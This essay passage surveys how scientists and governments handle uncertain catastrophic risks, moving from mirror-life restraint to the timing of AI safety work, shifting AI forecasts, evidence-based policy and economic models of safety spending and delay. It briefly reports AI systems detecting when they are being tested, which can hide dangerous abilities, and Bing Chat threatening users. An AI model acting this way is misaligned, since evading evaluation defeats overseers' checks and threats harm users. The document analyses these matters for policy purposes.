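Opinion shifted in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*. Some of them had wanted for years to make mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that there was much danger. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments had shown that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments the body uses to start an immune response, and do not reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not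 infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve, because common species can live on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Adamala and colleagues thought that the ability to build mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and they wanted people to stop well short of it. Laboratories could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but removing this safeguard would be fairly easy once such a bacterium existed. Drugs might protect some people but not whole ecosystems. They therefore recommended that nobody make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because it may lead to longer-lasting medicines.

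Scientists responded quickly. Two of the 38 write in Think Global Health that they know of nobody who still aims to create mirror life. After a February 2025 meeting, again at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe.

Governments have been slower to act. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that policy commitments were still lacking. The first large one came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for a list of dangerous experiments. A footnote puts the creation of mirror organisms on the list. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and such a ban would require further action, including legislation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*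 calls for international "red lines" well before the technology is feasible, but no treaty sets any.

The present approach to mirror life is almost the opposite of Szilard's. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would be impossible, because the materials and skills are available around the world, and dangerous, because rivals would suspect each other. It recommends that the United States work with China from the beginning. The head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute is already one of the four chairs of a group that the Carnegie Endowment has convened to draft policy.

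Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. If he is right, the world has still lost little by not building them, because they have few uses that other methods could not serve. Banning earlier steps in the research would mean giving up more. Biologists disagree about whether anyone should make a mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins in a cell. It would make useful mirror molecules easier to produce, but it is also a major step towards a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, advises against drawing the line "just before the final bad outcome", because then even a small breach puts the world at risk. The molecular biologist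 Ting Zhu, quoted in Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, warns that protecting humanity in advance from distant risks "can be slippery".

It is too early to call the effort a success. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away, so the promise not to build it is easy to keep for now. It will be harder to keep when the parts are cheap. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that any system of rules has to expect violations. With most dangerous technologies, society can limit the damage from a violation, but a single mirror bacterium might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

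### How far AI resembles these cases

When scientists held something back, few people could have gone ahead, and the scientists could say exactly what they were withholding. AI partly meets the first condition. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable systems, so few people would have to agree. But in early 1939 only two groups were doing the experiment that mattered, and one refusal still defeated the plan. AI companies have the same reasons to refuse that Joliot had, and far more money at stake.

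Breit's committee is also a poor model for stopping a technology. It succeeded when France was falling and American physicists had a common enemy, and it kept results from Germany while American research continued. This gave one side an advantage but did not slow the arrival of nuclear weapons, and Szilard himself had helped persuade the US government to support the research. An agreement among one country's AI companies might likewise protect their lead without giving anyone more time to develop safeguards.

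The second condition is harder to meet for AI. Fermi could withhold one number, and biologists can refuse to make a mirror genome. But AI systems take over research one task at a time, and no single experiment separates a helpful programming assistant from a system that builds its own successor. Current proposals to slow AI therefore have to set a limit at some point in this gradual process, such as on how much research AI systems may do unsupervised.

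Mirror life is also an unusually easy case because, as Oehm points out, the useful molecules are separate from the dangerous organisms. With AI, the useful system may also be the dangerous one. A system that can do the work of a thousand researchers is valuable and dangerous for the same reason, so holding it back would sacrifice much more than delaying a few papers would.

No one has a calculation like LA-602 for an intelligence explosion. The physicists could set an upper limit on a reaction they had never measured because they knew the size of a nucleus. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much an AI system can improve its successor. Thorstad's bottlenecks might provide one if someone could show that they hold no matter how capable AI systems become.

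The easiest part of the recombinant DNA case for AI companies and governments to copy is how the rules changed. They could begin with strict precautions and say in advance what evidence would justify relaxing them. The biologists got their evidence by giving altered bacteria to mice, but tests on today's AI systems are weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

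## When to do the work if the date is unknown, 2014 to 2026

The value of a year of work can depend on when it is done, which the table of arrival dates above ignored. A safety method developed early may be worth nothing if it was designed for the wrong kind of machine, while a student who finishes a degree early has more years in which to use it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord tried to work out which tasks should be done early and which late. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and his main example was AI.

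### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's reason for waiting is that distant dangers are harder to see clearly, which he calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the biggest danger, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation instead. She could not have known this at the start, but she could have waited until she knew more.

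However, Ord gives four reasons to start early. The first is course setting, which means checking whether an effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. If a movement trains specialists to fight one danger when it needs people who can switch between dangers, it wastes more effort each year until someone notices. Self-improvement is also more useful the sooner it happens, as with the student's degree, or an organisation that becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse.

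Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can increase labour much faster, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well lead to a hundred hours of other people's work. He added that a movement's growth slows once it has reached the people who are easiest to persuade, and that growing too fast could change its values or make it collapse.

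Ord's last reason was serial depth. In some research, each result depends on the one before, so extra staff do not help much, just as builders cannot start the second storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the structure of the first. He was least sure of this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than the decades some people wanted for AI.

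Ord guessed that these effects are large. Specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on particular dangers to the decades after that. Hanson similarly advised people to accumulate general resources and wait, but Ord also wanted them to build a movement.

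Ord did allow for some early research. It could show whether a danger was credible, earn the subject enough academic respect to attract many more researchers, and keep supporters interested, since a movement that stays abstract for years is hard to sustain.

The two factors of ten are guesses, and the one for growth depends on somebody eventually doing the research. At some point, recruits therefore have to stop recruiting and start on the research itself. Ord's schedule sets that point by counting back from a date that nobody knows.

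### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a response to Ord, that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do some research early. If AI arrives soon, hardly anyone will have worked on making it safe except those already doing so, whereas many more people will have had time to if it arrives late.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was also at Oxford, compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI that arrives soon (S, within 20 years) with one aimed at AI that arrives later (L, in 20 to 70 years). The ratio of their values is

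v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of each case. The relevance *n* is how useful a unit of today's work would be, allowing for nearsightedness. *r* is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. The last fraction is inverted because extra work matters less when a lot has already been done.

Under the model's assumptions, nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, say 10 percentage points. One more researcher-year adds about 0.043 points if people will do 100 researcher-years of work before an early arrival, but only a tenth as much, about 0.0043 points, if they will do 1,000 before a late one.

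Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute for estimates and took the medians. They thought that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival as to a late one, and that 10 times as much total work would be done before a late arrival as before an early one. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as one aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely.

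This version leaves out growth, so he made a second one in which work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially in this way, someone who raises it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher permanently, and the date no longer matters. The effect of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, because a small field is easier to enlarge by 1%. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which slightly favours late arrival.

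The individual estimates varied so much that the medians deserve little weight. In the first model, work on late arrival is about eight times as valuable as work on early arrival if every term takes its lowest estimate, but work on early arrival is about 150 times as valuable if every term takes its highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was worth vastly more than the other, so people should do both. He suspected that people were neglecting work on early arrival.

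He also explained why they might neglect it. If somebody correctly thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will come soon, 99 times out of 100 it will not, and in hindsight the chance will look like zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem a waste of time.

### How the forecasts moved

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate was that roughly human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040, while the median among the leading researchers was 2050.

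Forecasts later became much shorter. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years away to about 5, according to a graph reproduced in Ord's essay for Forethought. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers at the main AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined answer in 2022 was an even chance by 2060, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was an even chance by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 2023 group gave 2116, so the wording of the question affected the estimate more than a year of progress did.

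Ord also cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observes that "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed their meaning. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away, and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take that long. Many people with "long timelines" now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which the earlier group considered soon enough to start preparing.

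Even the shorter forecasts mostly predicted AI progress too late. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but his own forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark was more than three years too late. Forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

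By late 2026, experts disagreed more than ever about how long was left. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They mean a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human team in the world with no AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of new evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research.

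A larger panel expects a much later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May of when, if ever, AI will beat 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

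The difference in what the two groups were forecasting hardly explains a gap of more than twenty years, though a company could have a superhuman AI researcher before it could sell a cheap replacement for every office worker. Todd's comparison is a reason to give the earlier dates more weight, because forecasters like those on the panel have recently expected progress to be slower than it was. But a forecast that moves by more than a year in three months is not precise either. The same group had already changed its forecast once in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only small changes.

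Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, only two years earlier than the survey median he used in 2014, although the two forecasts define the event differently. His old assumption about the date may therefore be roughly right, but his schedule was weak because it concentrated on one range of dates. He advised a decade of growth and course setting, which ended in 2024, followed by decades of research. This schedule leaves 14 years for research if transformative AI comes in 2038, but only three if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

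Cotton-Barratt's model handles the change better. His 2015 boundary between soon and later was 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is equally likely to arrive before or after that year can replace 0.22 with 1. The first model then gives 15 and the second gives 3. Much more work on early arrival is now under way, which lowers the first figure. But even if the total work done before a late arrival were only twice the total before an early one, instead of ten times, the first model would still give 3.

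### What the early work produced

Some of the growth that Ord recommended took place. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and many governments want their help. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites an estimate that funding in effective altruism, a movement that Ord helped to start, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021 and reached about $46 billion. That total included the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose bankruptcy in November 2022 showed that Ord's warning about collapse was also sound.

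It is harder to say whether the movement struck the right balance. In 2026, a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers this above the copy of Ord's article from the Global Priorities Project. One reader replied that the movement still had too few talented and powerful people for problems of this size, and had several times taken staff and money from projects that were helping it grow. This suggests that people followed Ord's advice too little, but it is one person's impression.

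The early theorists also supplied concepts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began by assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 it dropped that assumption and turned to the problem now called alignment. MIRI could find this mistake by thinking, without a powerful machine to study. The change was also course setting in Ord's sense, because otherwise MIRI would have gone on trying to hasten superhuman AI.

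The clearest success in technical research came from researchers working with the AI systems of the time. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. They repeatedly showed a person two short clips of the robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a neural network to predict the person's choices, and trained the robot to move in ways the network predicted the person would prefer. This took about 900 comparisons. Five years later, OpenAI used the same method to make ChatGPT follow instructions.

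This was specific research, done well before most people thought it urgent, and it became part of nearly every major AI system. It counts against Ord's guess that such work is worth less than a tenth of what it would be later. Ord could reply that it succeeded because it was not very nearsighted, since neural networks were already the leading approach when the researchers used them. The method is also limited for superhuman AI, because people cannot choose the better of two answers if they understand neither. And by making chatbots pleasant to use, it helped AI companies attract customers and money, so its effect on safety is mixed.

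MIRI's own technical programme is the best-documented failure. In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that people could align, as an alternative to the gradual numerical adjustment by which neural networks learn. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes its director, Nate Soares, who wrote that the project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether to blame the staff's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might come. MIRI spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, though not all of it on this project. It kept most of the research private, so few outsiders could check it or build on it.

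In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) extended this judgement to the whole field. It described progress on alignment, "including at MIRI", as small compared with what is needed, and made policy and public communication its priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was writing that research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

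After two decades of work, MIRI concluded that policy was more important, as Ord's imaginary researcher might after spending a decade on making AI safer. Nearsightedness explains only part of this. MIRI knowingly chose other approaches in 2017, when neural networks were already dominant, because it did not think anyone could make neural networks safe. The failure is also compatible with serial depth, since a long chain of theoretical results may have needed more time or an earlier start.

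Some readers of the 2024 update thought MIRI was giving up too soon. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the central problem, and that many of them shared assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it. On this view, the record shows only that a few similar people failed. This is a fair defence of theoretical research, but it does not help much if AGI is close, and MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years when polled in late 2023.

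### Whether the warnings sped up the race

None of Good's readers could have built the ultraintelligent machines he wrote about, but later warnings reached people who could. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In 2021 Amodei and other OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic, partly because they were worried about safety. So people who were worried about ultraintelligent machines helped create three of the leading AI companies, which now compete to build such machines.

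The history in Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) supports part of this charge, although he is answering a different one, that company leaders talk about extinction to promote their products. He replies that they were worried before they had any products. Amodei was discussing strategy with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before Amodei worked in technology. This is good evidence of sincerity, but it also makes it more plausible that the warnings influenced what he did next.

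The main reply is that the race would have happened without the warnings. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and large companies could see that they were worth money. Companies did not need to believe in superhuman AI to invest. Andrew Ng, for example, led Baidu's research while dismissing the worry about it. If somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, it might be better for some of the builders to be worried. Those who were worried contributed the human-feedback research, for example. In 2017 OpenAI's whole safety team was Amodei and Christiano.

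But builders who worried about AI had less success in preventing a race to build it. Alexander writes that Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO to avoid an arms race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

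The charge is therefore fairly convincing about who founded these companies and when, but much less so about whether anybody would be building such systems today without the warnings. Nobody can say by how many years the warnings delayed or hastened them. Even one year of acceleration would matter, because everyone working on safeguards would have a year less. Ord's case for growth assumes that most recruits will help, but a warning that dwells on how powerful the machine would be may also recruit people who want to build it.

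### Planning for every date at once

Ord returned to the question of timing in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*. He gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology. He argues that nearly everyone should have a similarly wide range, because well-informed people disagree, many know things the others do not, and anyone sure of a narrow range has to assume that the rest are mistaken.

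Even forecasters known for early dates have wide ranges. Kokotajlo's forecast at that time, for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work, had its peak in 2028. Yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord works out what this means for American politics:

| When such AI arrives | Chance |
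|---|---|
| During the current presidential term | 28% |
| During the next term | 35% |
| During the term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Although the next term is the most likely one, a planner who prepared only for it would be preparing for the wrong term about two-thirds of the time.

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to treat experts' uncertainty as permission to choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts consider no eruption credible too. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears up, which he thinks amounts to choosing the bluntest measures.

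He recommends hedging, which here means putting somewhat more effort into scenarios where AI arrives early than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting that AI will come early.

Ord's reason is that the world may be very different if AI comes late. By 2035 the leading companies, the main technologies and the governments in power may all have changed, and unemployment might have made regulation far more popular. American limits on chip exports to China might make sense if AI comes early, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry. Ord therefore advises people not to rely too heavily on plans made for today's politicians and companies, and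 to be more open to plans that would not work today.

A late arrival would also leave time for slow projects, such as training students or rising through a government department. Ord gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book needs to have an effect. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though Ord once thought it was too late to write another. If someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, he guesses it will still be their best about half the time after they take AI into account.

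That figure depends heavily on his forecast. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book begun in March 2026 would keep less than half its value, and with the forecasts of November 2026 it would keep even less. A slow project can still be worth doing if it is several times better than the alternatives, but fewer projects are that much better. Ord also accepts a version of Cotton-Barratt's point, that direct work on AI safety is worth more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later.

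Another asymmetry favours work aimed at early arrival. An emergency plan or safety test written for 2028 may still be useful in 2038 after some revision, but a research field that matures in 2036 is no help in 2028. Some measures do not stay useful, as the chip limits show. This suggests starting early on work that will stay useful, and being more careful with policies that other countries will have a decade to get around.

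Ord also worries about naming a year, because most people who hear a date remember it as a prediction and feel entitled to complain when it passes uneventfully. He expects this to happen with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others wrote as an illustration but many news outlets reported as a forecast. Eight months after his essay, Lifland and colleagues said in their headline that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. If it doesn't, people may dismiss the whole subject just when they have more time to prepare.

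## Acting before the evidence is in, 2023 to 2026

Governments also have to decide how sure they must be of a danger before they act, which Ord's advice to plan for many dates at once does not cover. In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a recurring scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

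Some of the evidence is also getting harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models more often detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. The dilemma is worst for an intelligence explosion, because only the event itself would be conclusive evidence that one can happen.

### Waiting for demonstrated harm

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He wrote that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged the veto, writing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should make new rules only once they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer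 systems.

The best reason for waiting is that a rule based on a guess may target the wrong thing and then be hard to remove. The overly strict American rules on recombinant DNA showed that the nearsightedness Ord describes applies to laws as much as to research.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar of proof favours inaction because the evidence that reaches policymakers is biased. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published what caused it. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. And there is no record of a new kind of failure until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

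Casper and colleagues also compare Lofgren's letter to the testimony of a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is weaker than it looks because by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. People also ask for evidence in good faith, so the similar wording does not show a similar motive.

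Their most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance may be a reason to delay a ban, but it makes labels more urgent, since people use them to find out what they are eating.

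Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind for AI. Developers would register their largest systems, let outsiders assess the risks, document how to shut a system down, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one of the 15, a government institute for studying AI. Companies may not produce such records voluntarily. Lawyers advise engineers against describing a product's dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury.

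Critics say reporting rules could lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence-based policy is meant to allow. A more serious limitation is that reports cover the systems companies already have, so they could show how much AI research those systems are doing but not how the next generation will behave.

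Casper and colleagues count a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 others among the calls for more evidence. Bommasani's group wanted a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues call the essay's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to guide anyone, and point out that five of the 17 had industry ties they did not disclose. But Bommasani's group also called for a registry of models, incident reporting and monitoring, without saying what regulators should do about them. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group argued that policy should both follow the evidence and speed up its production. This position lies between waiting and restricting, and is close to what Casper and colleagues want. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues took up the subject for a state working group in *The California Report on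 Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, after Newsom's veto.

The middle course has since gained wider support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, calls on policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers.

### Precaution, expected value and conditions

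Even with better reporting, people must decide what to do while the reports come in. One answer is precaution. If an activity could cause grave and irreversible harm, the people who want to go ahead must show that it is safe. The biologists who oppose mirror life reason this way, and forgoing it means giving up little.

Precaution is also an argument against delaying AI. If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would let people die, and those deaths are irreversible too. A rule that forbids every grave risk would then forbid both building advanced AI and not building it. Supporters of precaution can reply that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. That is a good reason to give extinction more weight, but it doesn't remove the need to compare the two harms.

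Expected value calculations compare options by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophes. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds from the deck, but for AI catastrophes there are neither past cases nor a precise model. People rely instead on personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

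Vast stakes make this worse. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion has the same expected value as saving 10,000 people. But nobody could tell whether a given policy lowers or raises the chance by that much, so people can use this arithmetic to justify any policy.

The case for early preparation does not depend on such small probabilities. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These are still personal judgements, but a government has to decide how much to spend whether or not it names a probability. If it spends nothing, it is acting as if the expected reduction in risk were worth less than the money.

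Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not justify restricting people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument is harder to answer, and it is a reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant or an emergency plan.

Conditional commitments avoid some of the dispute about probabilities. A company or government states in advance that it will take a certain measure if an AI system shows a certain capability. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without specified safeguards. A sceptic who expects that the condition will never be met has little reason to object. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, although most such efforts remain voluntary.

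The weakness of a conditional commitment is that whoever wrote the conditions can rewrite them once they become burdensome, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Some revision is reasonable, as it was for the rules on recombinant DNA, but the NIH had evidence from new experiments and was not competing with anyone. A conditional commitment also needs a test that the system cannot recognize as a test and, as with Etzioni's canaries, a safeguard that is ready in time.

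### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it infected. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones asks how much standard economics would recommend spending to reduce it. He assumes that AI will be developed and counts only the interests of people now alive.

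In the model, a typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. After about ten years there is a single moment of danger, at which everybody dies with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here u(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The best choice is to keep spending until another dollar would bring as much benefit through consumption as through a better chance of survival. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, Jones's main equation is

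*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

The effectiveness η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so even this rough calculation supports spending about 1.8% of GDP.

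In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it rises. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. According to Klement's summary for investors, *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, about four times what the US government spends on defence. The last two figures below also come from that summary.

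| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future generations also count | 29.5% |

When Jones drew the uncertain values at random many times, the average answer was above 8%. But if the other baseline values stay the same, his formula gives zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, or when spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable part. In either case, even the first dollar does more good as consumption.

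The model shows that the case for spending does not depend on tiny probabilities or on people who have not been born. Its estimate of how much to spend is much less reliable, because nobody has measured how well money reduces this risk. The baseline programme would cost more than a year and a half of GDP and lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. It is also doubtful that anyone could spend so much usefully, because too few people know how to do the work, and Ord's warning about misdirected effort would apply to most of it. If early work achieves almost nothing, as Hanson thinks, the optimal spending under the formula is zero.

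### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether AI should arrive later, a question Jones does not address. His answer may surprise readers who remember his image of children playing with a bomb. He argues that building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, not like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure nearly everything they die of, including ageing.

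His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the probability that the launch kills everybody. That holds for any *p* below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

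A later launch may be safer, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. In his model people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before a launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a rate *r* as safety research advances. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose that the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, four-fifths of whom would have survived a launch, which is also a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss roughly cancel, so the best delay is short, at about eight months. With a starting risk of 50% it is 9.4 years, and with 5% people should launch at once.

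Giving less weight to distant years of life lengthens the best delay. With a discount rate of 3% a year, it becomes 2.6 years for a 20% risk and 11.3 years for a 50% risk. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He prefers a policy that responds to safety tests to a fixed date, but warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

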